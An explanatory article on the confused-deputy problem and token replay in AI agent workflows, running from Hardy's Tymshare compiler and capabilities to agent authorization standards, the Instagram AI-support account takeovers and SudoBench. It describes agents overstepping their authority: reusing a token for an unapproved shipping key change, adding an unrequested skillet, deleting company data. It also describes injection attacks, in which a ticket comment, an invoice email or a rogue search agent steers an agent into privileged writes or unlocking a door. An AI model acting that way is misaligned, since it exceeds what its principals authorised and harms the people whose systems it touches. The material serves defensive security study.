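# The Confused-Deputy Problem and Credential Replay in Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows

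## Credentials and authority in a multi-step agent workflow

The confused-deputy problem is an access-control failure in which a program uses its own authority to do something for a requester who lacks that authority. A credential is a token, key or password that a service accepts as proof of identity or permission. Credential replay means presenting a credential, message or authorization again to get an effect beyond what the grant allowed. Both problems are older than AI agents, but they recur with agents because an agent holds credentials, and how it uses them is determined while it runs. An ordinary program with the key to a billing system makes the calls its programmers wrote, while an agent with the same key makes whatever calls a language model selects after reading a task description, a web page or a support ticket.

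### The agent loop

A language model produces text and cannot by itself send an email or change a database. An AI agent combines a model with a program that carries out such actions. The developer first gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a specification of its inputs. To use a tool, the model outputs a tool call, which is structured text containing the tool's name and input values. The program reads the call, runs the matching code, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which may answer with another call. The cycle ends when the model gives a final answer or another stopping condition applies, such as a length limit.

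A model requests a tool call, and a program outside the model carries it out. This is true even for the few tools, such as web search, whose code the model's provider runs on its own servers. Anthropic's developer guide, *How tool use works*, states that "the model never runs anything on its own". OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same cycle in five steps and advises developers to expect several calls in one response. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common interface between models and tools. A growing share of these tools take actions.

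The model doesn't need to see a credential in this cycle, since the program can attach one when it runs the call. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) require that the model have no access to the agent's credentials, because someone could plant text in the material it reads to induce it to disclose them. Their document is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft is not itself a standard, though an IETF working group has adopted it and replaced it with a successor. One way to follow the rule is to use a credential vault, which *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes as encrypted storage separate from the agent's code.

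A vault protects a secret but does much less to control how it is used. A model that has never seen a key can still produce a tool call, and the program will then attach the key to that call. The failures in the example below are all of this kind, and none requires anyone to steal the key.

### Ticket 17

The example is invented. A company runs 40 services, among them billing, payroll and shipping. Each service has an API key, a long secret string that other programs send to show that they may use it. Someone has published the billing service's key by accident, and an engineer opens ticket 17 to ask for a replacement. The company's operations agent takes the ticket and works through seven steps:

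1. Read ticket 17.
2. Ask the engineer on duty to approve a new key for the billing service, and wait for the approval.
3. Obtain a credential from the company's authorization server, the system that issues tokens.
4. Send the company's key service a request to replace the billing key.
5. Load the new key into the billing service.
6. Verify that billing works with the new key and that the old key has stopped working.
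7. Close the ticket.

Each step takes one or more turns of the agent loop. Only step 4 changes a key. The key service manages the keys of all 40 services. In this workflow it is also the receiving service, the system that checks a request and makes its effect permanent.

In step 3, the agent obtains a bearer token. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines this as a token that anyone who has it can use in any way that any other holder can, without proving that they hold a cryptographic key. The leaked billing key works the same way, which is why the company has to replace it. A token is still better than that kind of API key. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an antipattern for agent identity because they carry no identity, usually last a long time and are hard to replace, whereas a token can name the agent and expire automatically.

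### What the token contains and what the key service checks

The company issues its tokens under OAuth 2.0, a widely used framework that lets a person give a program limited access to a service without handing over a password. Once the person approves, the authorization server issues a token to the program, which presents it to the service with each request. OAuth does not prescribe a token format, but a common choice is the JSON Web Token, a short signed list of named fields. Bertocci's *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* specifies which fields such an access token carries. The issuer, subject, audience and expiry fields come from the general standard, the IETF's *JSON Web Token (JWT)*. For ticket 17, the fields might read as follows.

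| Field | Meaning | Value for ticket 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer (`iss`) | The server that issued the token | The company's authorization server |
| Subject (`sub`) | The person or system for whom the agent acts | The engineer on duty |
| Client (`client_id`) | The program that received the token | The operations agent |
| Audience (`aud`) | The service that should accept the token | The key service |
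| Scope (`scope`) | The operations and resources that the token permits | Replace keys, on any service |
| Issue time (`iat`) | When the token was issued | 10:00 |
| Expiry (`exp`) | When the token stops working | 11:00 |
| Token identifier (`jti`) | A label unique to this token | A random string |

When a request arrives, the key service first validates the token. Bertocci's profile requires it to confirm that the token is an access token rather than another signed document, that the issuer is the expected one, that the audience field names the key service, that the signature is valid under the issuer's published keys, and that the token has not expired, with a few minutes' allowance for clock differences. The signature prevents the agent, or anyone else, from changing the scope or extending the expiry time. If any check fails, the key service returns an "invalid token" error, with status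 code 401 in Jones and Hardt's scheme.

The service must then decide whether the token permits this particular request. If the scope is too narrow, the service usually returns status code 403, "insufficient scope". Bertocci tells the service to consider the scope together with any other contextual information it has, but the standard doesn't specify how to make the decision. A company can therefore follow the standard exactly and still have a key service that compares one word in the token with one word in the request.

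The required checks do not include counting how many times a token has been used. A service could in principle record each token's unique identifier and refuse the token the second time, but an ordinary access token is supposed to work for many requests. Jones and Hardt list token replay, in which an attacker presents a token that has already been used, as a threat. They recommend short lifetimes and encrypted connections, which keep an eavesdropper from copying the token. Encryption does not stop an agent that legitimately holds the token from sending the same request twice.

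### Authentication and authorization

Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorization determines what the caller may do. The signature, issuer and client fields mostly serve authentication, while the scope serves authorization. A bearer token gives weaker authentication than the table suggests, because it shows only that the caller has a token issued to the operations agent, which could be a stolen copy.

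Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent may hold a valid token and still lack delegated authority for a specific request. The distinction matters because a valid token is easy to mistake for that authority. They treat the model's output as an input to the authorization decision, never as the decision itself. A separate system has to make that decision based on whose authority the agent is exercising and for which task.

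*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes authority from permissions, grants and approvals. A principal is a person, program or agent to which an organisation assigns permissions, and its authority covers a range of resources and effects. A permission is one allowed operation within that range. A grant delegates part of a user's authority to an agent under stated conditions, and an approval is a person's explicit confirmation of a sensitive operation. On ticket 17, the engineer on duty approved a new key for billing, but the token permits a new key for anything. The key service receives the token but has no record of the conversation in which the engineer gave approval, so it cannot enforce the limit to billing.

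Kasselman and colleagues address this gap by stating that a confirmation in the agent's own interface does not by itself constitute authorization. Their draft requires the agent to turn the confirmation into a grant from the authorization server before it accesses the protected resource. That rule is sound, but it helps ticket 17 only if the grant is as narrow as the approval, and in common practice it is not. Surapani and colleagues note that an ordinary scope such as `files.read` does not encode a task's purpose, a limit on the number of calls, or an expiry when the task ends. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a design for hardware-held agent keys, describes agents' current credentials as "ambient, exportable, broadly scoped bearer secrets". "Exportable" means that someone can copy them elsewhere. "Ambient" means that the permission applies to whatever the program names, without the program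 specifying which grant it is relying on.

Such broad tokens are partly the result of carelessness, but an agent also often discovers what it needs only after it has started work. Zhou and Zhang count this among the basic difficulties of the field, because someone has to delegate authority before the plan is complete. A token that is too narrow stops the work partway through. After an administrator has seen that happen a few times, the simplest remedy is to widen the scope.

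### How much authority is left over

The agent receives its token at 10:00 and closes ticket 17 at about 10:04. The task requires changing one key on one service, but the token allows changes on 40 services for 60 minutes. The token therefore covers 40 × 60 = 2,400 service-minutes of access, about 600 times the 1 × 4 = 4 that the task needs.

There is no such ratio for the number of changes, because the token doesn't limit them. An agent that replaced one key every ten seconds could make 360 replacements before 11:00, and the key service would accept them all.

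The figure of 600 does not measure risk, because a harmful change takes about a second and payroll may matter more than twenty other services together. If the company cut the lifetime to five minutes, the product would fall from 2,400 to 200 service-minutes, but payroll would be as exposed as before during those five minutes. A 60-minute lifetime is not unusually lax. Ticket 17 complies with Jones and Hardt's recommendation that tokens last an hour or less, and the token in their sample response lasts 3,600 seconds.

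The unused authority can cause damage in several ways. In each case below, the key service receives a genuine, unexpired token with sufficient scope. Suppose first that someone with no authority over payroll comments on ticket 17, asking the agent to replace the payroll key as well and post the new one in the ticket. If the agent complies, it becomes a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority to make a change that the commenter could not have made.

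A second case can occur without an outsider. The agent closes ticket 17 at 10:04 and turns to a complaint about the shipping service. At 10:25 it concludes that a new shipping key would help, finds that the earlier token is still valid, and uses it, although nobody approved that change. This is reuse across steps, in which a credential issued for one step of a workflow is used outside that step.

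The last case involves only the billing key, so a token limited to billing would not prevent it. In step 4 the agent sends its request and the connection times out. The request may never have arrived, or the key service may have replaced the key and only the reply was lost. The agent sends the request again. Zhou and Zhang mention this hazard of agent workflows, in which a retry can repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown. If the first request succeeded and the two requests share no identifier that marks them as one action (an idempotency key), the key service replaces the billing key twice on one approval, and the agent's intended retry has the effect of a replay.

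## How a program with two sources of authority becomes a confused deputy

The request for a new payroll key in the comment on ticket 17 has the same structure as an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Norm Hardy described the incident and named the problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). He calls his account "a nearly true story", with inessential details changed, and dates the incident to about 1977.

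### Hardy's compiler

Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory called SYSX. A customer started it with the command `RUN (SYSX)FORT` and could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler ran with the customer's permissions, so it could write to any file the customer could.

Tymshare's programmers later made the compiler record which language features people used, in a file called `(SYSX)STAT`. To let it write there, they gave it a "home files license", which allowed a program to write files in the directory that held the program itself. The same directory also held `(SYSX)BILL`, the company's billing information. The loss then took four steps:

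1. A customer who had learned the name `(SYSX)BILL` ran the compiler and gave that name as the place for debugging output.
2. The compiler passed the name to the operating system in a request to open the file for writing.
3. The operating system found that the compiler had a home files license and opened the file.
4. The compiler wrote debugging output over the billing information.

Every permission check passed, as Tymshare's rules required. Hardy points out that the debugging code was correct when its programmers wrote it. It became wrong when Tymshare added the license, even though the code itself hadn't changed. To notice the danger, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

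Hardy considers several checks that the compiler might make and rejects them all. It can't refuse file names in other directories, because customers have good reasons to send output there. It also can't refuse names in SYSX, since a person with legitimate access might want output there. A rule against `(SYSX)BILL` alone would leave the directory's other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to extend the rule whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare's general rules for opening files had a similar problem, because each new permission made some secure program insecure and each new restriction broke a legitimate one. The last time Hardy wrote the rules down, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

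### The definition in symbols

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, states the problem formally. A privilege is a pair (*o*, *r*), where *o* is an operation and *r* is a resource, and Priv(*p*) is the set of privileges that principal *p* holds. A confused deputy occurs when there are a user *U*, a deputy *D* and a privilege (*o*, *r*) such that:

1. (*o*, *r*) ∉ Priv(*U*), so the user lacks the privilege;
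2. (*o*, *r*) ∈ Priv(*D*), so the deputy has it;
3. *U* sends a request to *D*;
4. as a consequence of the request, *D* executes (*o*, *r*).

In Hardy's case *o* is "write" and *r* is `(SYSX)BILL`, and all four conditions hold. They also hold, however, when the compiler does exactly what Tymshare wanted:

| | Debugging output to `(SYSX)BILL` | Statistics to `(SYSX)STAT` | Debugging output to the customer's own file |
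|---|---|---|---|
| Customer lacks the privilege | Yes | Yes | No |
| Compiler has the privilege | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Customer sends a request | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compiler writes the file as a result | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Customer chose the file | Yes | No | Yes |

The last row separates the attack from the routine recording of statistics, although it is not one of the four conditions. Gallo therefore refines the definition to require that the request designate the target and that the requester not have been entitled to bring the action about. Someone can be entitled to bring about an action without being entitled to perform it. For example, a customer of a payment service cannot move money between banks directly but is entitled to cause a payment, so a service that makes the payment with its own banking privileges is not a confused deputy.

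The computer scientist Alan Karp gives a shorter definition in Miller's mailing-list thread *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy* (2026): "A confused deputy uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else." This definition is easier to remember, but taken literally it also covers the payment service, because it leaves out what the requester was entitled to do.

### Why the permission check cannot catch it

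The compiler had authority from two sources. The customer's permissions were for the debugging output, and the license was for the statistics. To open a file, the compiler supplied only a name, and the operating system looked for any permission that covered that name. The request did not record which permission the programmers had meant for which file.

The license was thus ambient authority, as agents' credentials often are. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, compare such authority to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens by itself for anyone allowed through. File permissions in Unix work this way. A program passes a file name to `open()` without choosing a credential, and the call succeeds or fails.

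No adjustment can fix such a rule. Suppose the operating system decides by looking only at the program, the operation and the file. It should let the compiler write `(SYSX)STAT` to record statistics, but not when a customer has named that file for debugging output. The rule receives the same three inputs both times and must return the same answer, so it is wrong in one of the two cases. Gallo proves more generally that if two events share the privilege (*o*, *r*) and differ only in the chain of causes behind them, a policy that ignores that chain gives both the same verdict.

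This is also why shrinking the compiler's rights does not solve the problem. Tymshare could have replaced the license for the whole directory with permission to write `(SYSX)STAT` alone. That would have saved the billing information, but a customer could still have named `(SYSX)STAT` and destroyed the statistics, because the compiler needs that permission for its own work. Karp goes further, arguing that the principle of least privilege, which limits each program to the permissions its task requires, has nothing to do with confused deputies. He is right that least privilege leaves the mechanism in place, but his claim is too strong as practical advice because least privilege determines how much damage a confused deputy can do.

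### Letting the program say whose authority it is using

Tymshare's fix was a new system call that let a program "switch hats", selecting either its license or the customer's permissions before it opened a file. The compiler could then request the debugging file under the customer's permissions, and the operating system would refuse access to `(SYSX)BILL`. This worked for the compiler but did not generalise well. Some applications soon needed more than two sources of authority, and other mechanisms besides file access had the same problem.

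Tymshare's repair keeps ordinary access control, in which the system stores with each resource an access list of who may use it. Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992), in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, offer a more general way to make these lists depend on the source of a request. In their notation, *A* | *B* is a compound principal meaning *A* quoting *B*, and an access list can name compound principals as well as simple ones. Applied to Hardy's case, the list for `(SYSX)STAT` would admit the compiler but not the compiler quoting a customer. The system could then distinguish the two writes that the simple rule treated alike, because they would come from different principals. However, *A* supplies the quotation, and Lampson and colleagues note that *A* could be mistaken or lying about what *B* said. The method therefore protects `(SYSX)STAT` only if the compiler's programmers ensure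 that it labels every request correctly.

Stack inspection, which the Java and .NET runtimes adopted, does some of this labelling automatically. Abadi and Fournet (2003) explain in *Access Control based on Execution History* that the runtime keeps a stack of the pieces of code that have called one another and not yet finished, and allows only actions that all of them have permission to take. If untrusted code calls a trusted library, the library temporarily loses every permission that its caller lacks. If the customer's rights replaced the caller's, this rule would protect `(SYSX)BILL` without any change to the compiler. It would also stop the compiler from writing its statistics, so a programmer would have to restore the compiler's full permissions explicitly for that one write, and a mistake there would bring the problem back.

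Abadi and Fournet also identify a gap in checking only the code that is on the stack. Suppose a trusted library calls an untrusted method `m()`, which changes the variable *s* and returns, and the library then deletes the file that *s* names. The runtime ignores `m()` when it checks the deletion, because `m()` has already left the stack. Their alternative computes permissions from all the code that has run, including code that has returned. If `m()` isn't allowed to delete files, the deletion fails unless the library explicitly restores the right.

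### The capability answer

Hardy concluded that a program should not present a name and a permission separately. His design uses capabilities, which are unforgeable references that each name an object and carry the right to act on it. The compiler permanently holds a capability for the statistics file and uses it to write statistics. The customer supplies another for the debugging output, which the compiler uses to write that output. A customer who may not write to `(SYSX)BILL` has no capability for that file and so cannot pass one to the compiler. The compiler needs no list of forbidden names, because it never handles a file name.

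A Unix file descriptor, which refers to a file that a program has already opened, is close to this. Suppose the customer's command shell opens the output file under the customer's permissions and passes the descriptor to the compiler. If the customer names `(SYSX)BILL` as the output file, the operating system refuses to open it before the compiler is involved.

Miller and colleagues distinguish two properties that make this work. "No ambient authority" means that a program must select the authority it uses. "No designation without authority" means that it cannot refer to a resource without the right to use it. The first property allows a program to avoid confusion but does not guarantee that it will, since a program with several labelled credentials can still try each one until a request succeeds. The second prevents this when someone else supplies the target, because the reference carries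 the requester's own authority and the program needs no other credential.

Gallo accepts that this makes the classical confused deputy impossible, not just less likely, during the call in which the requester hands over the capability. The guarantee no longer holds if the program keeps the capability and later uses it for an unrelated request.

A careless design can also break the guarantee within one call. In *Confused deputy*, Karp (2026) asked a mailing list whether anyone had proved that capability systems exclude the problem. William Leslie replied that a deputy can put its own capabilities in a table and let the client choose one by its position. The client then designates the resource and the deputy supplies the permission, just as Hardy's compiler did. Miller answered that the argument in the 2003 paper holds for a deputy that uses only capabilities to designate resources. He called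 this a severe restriction that many normal programs do not meet, though he thinks most of them are safe anyway.

### The dispute with access lists

Miller and colleagues argue that capabilities and access lists differ in how a program refers to a resource. Many computer scientists regarded the two as ways of storing the same information, a view Miller and colleagues call the Equivalence Myth. Both can be drawn as a table with a row for each program or user, a column for each resource, and the permitted operations in the cells. An access list is a column, stored with the resource, and a list of capabilities is a row, stored with the program. The table omits how the program refers to the resource. With an access list, the permission is stored with the resource, so the program needs a separate name to reach it. Access lists therefore always separate the name from the permission, which is what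 caused Hardy's compiler to fail.

Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, confirmed the difference mathematically. They defined a small programming language and gave it two sets of rules. The access-control rules let a program hold a reference that it has no right to write through, and check that right when the program tries to write. The capability rules prevent the program from obtaining such a reference. Every program that runs under the capability rules also runs under the access-control rules, but some programs run only under the access-control rules. Only the capability rules stop the attack on a simplified version of Hardy's compiler.

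Rajani and colleagues also show that capabilities do not prevent all confused-deputy attacks. They count a program as free of such attacks if, for every protected location, the attacker either cannot influence its final value or could have written that value directly. A deputy with capabilities can fail this test because it may use its own capability to write an attacker-supplied value to a target its programmers chose. They compare this to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ends up as a command to a database. They found conditions under which capabilities are sufficient, but describe them as too strong for almost any practical language. They instead propose tracking which principals have influenced each value and blocking writes of untrusted values to protected locations. The complete version prevents every attack that meets their definition, but adds more runtime overhead.

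Part of this disagreement is about what "confused deputy" means. Karp would not call SQL injection a confused-deputy problem, because the attacker does not choose the resource, and he says the same of improperly sanitised input generally. Under either definition, a capability controls where a deputy can write on someone's behalf but not what it writes.

Leichter (2015), in *Do capabilities work?*, defends access lists and argues that *Capability Myths Demolished* picks examples that suit capabilities. He offers one that does not, a file that only people who currently work in Area 51 may open. An access list can test that condition whenever someone tries to open the file. A capability system would have to hand out and withdraw capabilities as people joined and left, and Leichter suspects that it would end up keeping a hidden access list to do so. He also complains that the paper allows capability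 systems to use clever extensions but holds access lists to their simplest form. Frantz (2015), replying on the same mailing list under the title *Capability Myths Demolished*, denies this and says that the paper uses no extensions to the object-capability model, which systems built in the 1970s already followed. Gutmann (2015), in another reply under that title, doubts that theoretical solutions of this kind necessarily work in practice. He adds elsewhere in the exchange that Unix and Windows use groups and permissions because these express most of what users want.

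Leichter's example is good, but it concerns who may reach a file at a given moment. It does not show how an ordinary access list would have protected `(SYSX)BILL`, where the operating system correctly identified the program making the request and still wrongly allowed it. Gutmann's point about adoption is stronger. Most deployed systems use access lists, and their designers have usually dealt with confused deputies by adding information to particular requests, as on the web and in the cloud.

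### Cross-site request forgery

A web browser becomes a confused deputy when one site causes it to send an authenticated request to another. Suppose the key service from ticket 17 has a web console, and the engineer on duty has logged in. The service gave the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that identifies the session, and the browser attaches it to every request to that service. The engineer then opens an unrelated page containing a hidden form that requests a new payroll key from the console. A script on the page submits the form, the browser attaches the cookie, and the key service replaces the key.

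The page's author lacks the privilege (replace key, payroll), but the browser can exercise it through the engineer's session on a target the page supplies. Tyler Close's *ACLs don't* (2009) traces this attack to the access-list model, which cannot make correct decisions when more than two principals are involved because it does not retain the necessary information from one message to the next. The key service receives a request from the engineer's browser and has no record that another site caused it.

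The usual fix is an anti-forgery token. The service places an unguessable value in each form it serves and rejects any submission without it. Browsers prevent a page on one site from reading pages on another, so the attacker's page can submit the form but cannot fill in the value. This moves the design partway towards capabilities, because the request now carries part of the authority. The later SameSite cookie setting makes the browser withhold the cookie from certain requests that other sites initiate. Neither measure helps if an attacker can run a script inside the console's own pages, because the script can read the token and the browser treats its requests as the site's own.

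### The external ID in cloud services

Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider, encountered the problem in arrangements between its customers and outside vendors. AWS's *The confused deputy problem* describes an invented vendor, Example Corp, which monitors many customers' accounts to help them reduce costs. Each customer creates a role, a set of permissions that someone outside the account can assume, and states in the role's trust policy that Example Corp may assume it. The customer then gives Example Corp the role's identifier.

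That identifier is only a name, and the AWS Security Blog explains that another customer who guesses or obtains it can give it to Example Corp as their own. Example Corp then assumes the role with its own credentials, which the trust policy permits, and the second customer gains access to the first customer's resources through Example Corp. Hardy's customer likewise supplied the name `(SYSX)BILL`.

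According to NCC Group's *Demystifying AWS’ AssumeRole and sts:ExternalId* (2019), the vendor needs a way to prove on whose behalf it is assuming the role. The external ID provides one. Example Corp assigns each customer a different identifier, say 12345 for the first, and the first customer adds a condition to the role's trust policy requiring that value. Whenever Example Corp assumes a role, it sends the identifier of the customer it is working for. If the second customer submits the first one's role, Example Corp sends the second customer's identifier, and AWS refuses the request. In the notation of Lampson and colleagues, the policy admits only Example Corp quoting the first customer.

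The external ID protects customers only if Example Corp assigns it. If customers could enter their own, an attacker who had learned the first customer's external ID could submit it with that customer's role. The customer must also include the external ID condition in the role's policy, but AWS treats this condition as optional. AWS therefore advises vendors to try assuming each new role without the correct external ID and, if the attempt succeeds, not to store the role until the customer has corrected the policy. FireMon's *Advanced Techniques for Defending AWS ExternalID and Cross-Account AssumeRole Access* quotes Praetorian, a security company that examined 90 vendors and found that 37% had not implemented the external ID correctly.

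## How an AI agent becomes a confused deputy

Example Corp can send the right external ID because its software tracks which customer it is serving. An AI agent often has no such record. The user's request, a retrieved email and the last tool's output all reach the model as one text, and the tool call that follows does not show which part led to it.

Surapani and colleagues describe three differences from the operating-system case. Hardy's compiler ran fixed code, whereas a model chooses its actions probabilistically, based on its prompt. The compiler combined two sources of authority in one program, but an agent's authority comes through a chain of people, companies, other agents and services. A hostile request can also reach an agent inside a document, an email or a tool's reply instead of as an explicit command. Because the model's choices are probabilistic, tests can only estimate how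 often an agent will carry out a request. It may refuse nine times and comply on the tenth, whereas one run was enough to show that the compiler would overwrite `(SYSX)BILL`.

Common agent software makes it unnecessarily hard for the model to tell who sent a message and what that sender may do. For *SudoBench*, Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026) read the source code of OpenClaw, an open-source system that connects models to chat channels and tools, and of three related systems. None of the four gives the model a stable identifier for the sender or a list of the sender's permissions. One of them, IronClaw, keeps such an identifier for other purposes but drops it before building the prompt. OpenClaw's developers chose this design because they assume the agent is a personal assistant with one trusted operator. That assumption fails for an agent like the one handling ticket 17, because many people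 can write in the ticket.

### A user asks for something only the agent may do

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who logs in to a company's agent and asks to see all employee salaries. The user has no access to the human resources database, but the agent does because it performs administrative tasks there. If the agent runs the query for this user, it becomes a confused deputy.

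They represent permissions as a set *R* of pairs, where (*a*, *b*) ∈ *R* means that *a* may access *b*. The attack occurs when the agent accesses a target for which

(user, target) ∉ *R* and (agent, target) ∈ *R*.

These correspond to the first two conditions in Gallo's definition, and they need the same refinement. An employee who asks for their own payslip cannot open the database either, but is entitled to the answer. If the agent ran every query with the employee's database permissions, that would stop the attack but also block the payslip request. The company therefore needs a separate rule for what each employee may obtain through the agent.

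Better authentication does not help here, because the system already knows who the user is. Siu, He and colleagues nevertheless classify the salary case as a failure of "source authorization", which their framework defines by whether an instruction comes from an authenticated source. The salary request does come from one, but it fails the separate condition on permissions.

### A document or email gives the order

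The order can also come from someone who is not a user of the agent. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that the agent reads, and the agent follows them. Siu, He and colleagues count a case as indirect prompt injection only if the instruction comes from an unauthenticated source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. Without the second requirement, a recipe website that tells a cooking agent to bake at 350°F would count as an attacker, even though the user asked the agent to follow the recipe.

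Surapani and colleagues trace one such attack through an agent that handles invoices:

1. A user authorises an orchestrator, an agent that plans work and assigns parts of it to other agents, to summarise the invoices in an inbox.
2. The orchestrator reads a message that contains untrusted text.
3. The text requests a side effect, such as forwarding data or starting a payment.
4. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance agent but does not pass on the restriction that this task was read-only.
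5. The tool at the end of the chain receives a valid credential and carries out the write.
6. The service behind the tool authenticates the caller but cannot determine that an email caused the orchestrator to exceed the user's authorisation.

The restriction disappears in step 4. If it had been passed along with the request, the tool could have refused in step 5 even though the email had completely misled the orchestrator. Checking the user's permissions might not have helped, because someone who handles invoices may well be allowed to make payments, even though this user never requested one. In the salary case, the user made the request but lacked permission.

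### One agent asks another

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the same failure between agents. An agent that lacks a certain permission asks an agent that has it to perform the action, and the second agent treats the request as legitimate. According to the report, this happens partly because developers generally do not train models to question the authority of whoever writes the prompt. When agents work together, the writer is often another model. In a variant, the agent without the permission launches a new agent that has it and delegates the action to that agent.

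*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) demonstrates the attack in a household where an agent controls the smart locks. Someone installs a third-party search agent whose system prompt, which the household cannot see, instructs it to send messages that lead the lock agent to unlock a door. The attack also works with a benign search agent, because an attacker can place the instruction in content that the agent retrieves. In both cases, each agent uses only tools it has permission to use, but the lock agent unlocks the door at a stranger's direction.

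Reid and colleagues recommend a fresh authorisation check at every privileged action and narrower permissions at each handoff, which delegation tokens can carry. According to *Conflux* (2026), an action escalates privilege if any principal who influenced it lacks permission for it when the system carries it out. This condition covers the salary request, the invoice email and the lock agent, but on its own it is strict. The engineer who opened ticket 17 may have no right to replace keys, yet the ticket influenced the replacement. The legitimate change would therefore count as an escalation unless the system let the duty engineer's approval cover that influence.

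### The Instagram account takeovers

In spring 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support assistant. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to the attorney general of Nebraska, explains that the assistant could email password reset links to people who had lost access to their accounts. Because of a bug in a separate part of the code, the system did not check that the email address a person supplied matched the one on the account, so attackers could have reset links for other people's accounts sent to their own addresses. They could then set a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code sent to a phone.

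Krebs on Security (2026) reported that attackers briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. Meta told users in its *Notice of security incident* (2026) that unauthorised access may have occurred between 17 April and 31 May. Meta discovered the problem on 31 May and disabled the tool the same day.

Meta's filing in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) gives the number of people affected as 20,225, which is an upper bound. Meta counted users without two-factor authentication whose passwords were reset through the tool and whose accounts an unauthorised party had probably entered, but some of them may have reset their own passwords. The letter to Nebraska describes that state's count of 37 users as an "upper bound", and SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* reports the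 same qualification for the total.

Soon afterwards, Isaac and Tan (2026) reported a larger figure in *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*, citing internal Meta documents that put the number of accounts affected by the flaw at roughly 34,000. Attackers breached 20,000 of these and changed the usernames of more than 3,500. Europa Press' *La brecha de seguridad en la IA de soporte de Meta* (2026) presents 34,000 as an increase on the earlier count, but both figures could be correct if Meta's filing covers only the breached accounts.

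The case meets Gallo's definition, including the refinement. The attackers had no right to a reset link for someone else's account, but Meta's system had the power to send one and did so because they asked and named the account. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* calls this both a confused-deputy attack and a prompt injection. The second label fits poorly if Meta's description is right, because the attackers asked for a service the tool existed to provide and did not need to plant text or override the assistant's instructions. The Decoder also states that the attackers bypassed two-factor authentication, but Meta's letter contradicts this. According to Krebs on Security, the attackers said the method failed on accounts with two-factor authentication.

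Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, told Isaac and Tan that back-end checks had failed and that "it wasn't due to the AI agent itself". This is a reasonable description of the bug, because an ordinary web form using the same code would presumably have sent the same links. It is a weaker defence of the design, because Meta let an assistant that anyone could talk to start password resets, and a single failed check was then enough to let an attacker take over an account without two-factor authentication.

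### Prompt injection and token theft

Writers on agent security often combine these terms. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), for example, defines a confused deputy as an agent manipulated by injected content into using its authority for an attacker's goal. That definition leaves out the salary request and the Instagram takeovers, which involved no injection. The terms are easier to apply if "confused deputy" refers to whose authority the agent uses, "prompt injection" to how someone got the model to act, and "token theft" to who ends up with the credential, so that each can occur without the others.

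| Case | Agent uses authority that the requester lacks | Planted text redirects the model | Outsider obtains a credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks the agent for all salaries | Yes | No | No |
| Text on a web page leads the agent to tell an engineer, wrongly, that a leaked key is harmless | No | Yes | No |
| An outsider copies the agent's token from a log file and presents it to the key service | No | No | Yes |
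| A comment on ticket 17 leads the agent to replace the payroll key and post the new one in the ticket | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If the token worked only with a cryptographic key held by the agent, the outsider with the log file could not use it, but the agent would still answer the salary request. Checking the user's permissions would stop the salary request. It might not stop the agent from acting on the comment on ticket 17, because the token sent to the key service carries the duty engineer's name, and that engineer may be allowed to replace the payroll key.

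### When nobody less privileged made a request

Some people also use "confused deputy" for an agent that exceeds its task on its own. Siu, He and colleagues describe a cooking agent whose user asks it to find a recipe and order the ingredients. The recipe recommends a particular brand of pan, and the agent adds a skillet to the cart. They call this task drift because no outside source told the agent to buy it. Similarly, in the PocketOS deletion, a coding agent destroyed a company's data with a token meant for other work.

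These are not confused deputies under Gallo's definition, because no user who lacked the privilege requested the action. Under Karp's shorter definition, a deputy uses its permissions on a resource that someone else designates. That might include the skillet case, since the recipe named the pan.

The shipping key from ticket 17's aftermath is a harder case. Suppose a warehouse worker with no authority over keys complained about the shipping service, and the agent replaced the key in response. All four of Gallo's original conditions hold, and only the refinement excludes the case, because the worker never designated the key. Excluding it is the better reading, since the worker wanted working shipments and the agent chose how to restore them. Calling the agent a confused deputy would also suggest the wrong fix, which is to check the requester's rights. If the duty engineer had made the same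 complaint, that check would have passed, and the agent would still have changed a key that nobody had asked it to change.

### How often agents misuse authority

Siu, Shi and colleagues built *SudoBench* from 135 pairs of scenarios in an invented consulting firm. Both scenarios in a pair have the same request, document and target, but differ in one fact that makes the action permissible in only one of them. In 45 pairs, that fact is whether the user has permission for what they ask. In another 45, a document gives the order, and the fact is whether its author is a verified colleague or an unverified party. In the remaining 45, a verified colleague's document gives the order, and the fact is whether the session's permissions cover it. A model passes a pair only if it acts in the permitted scenario and refrains in the other, so a model that always refuses scores zero.

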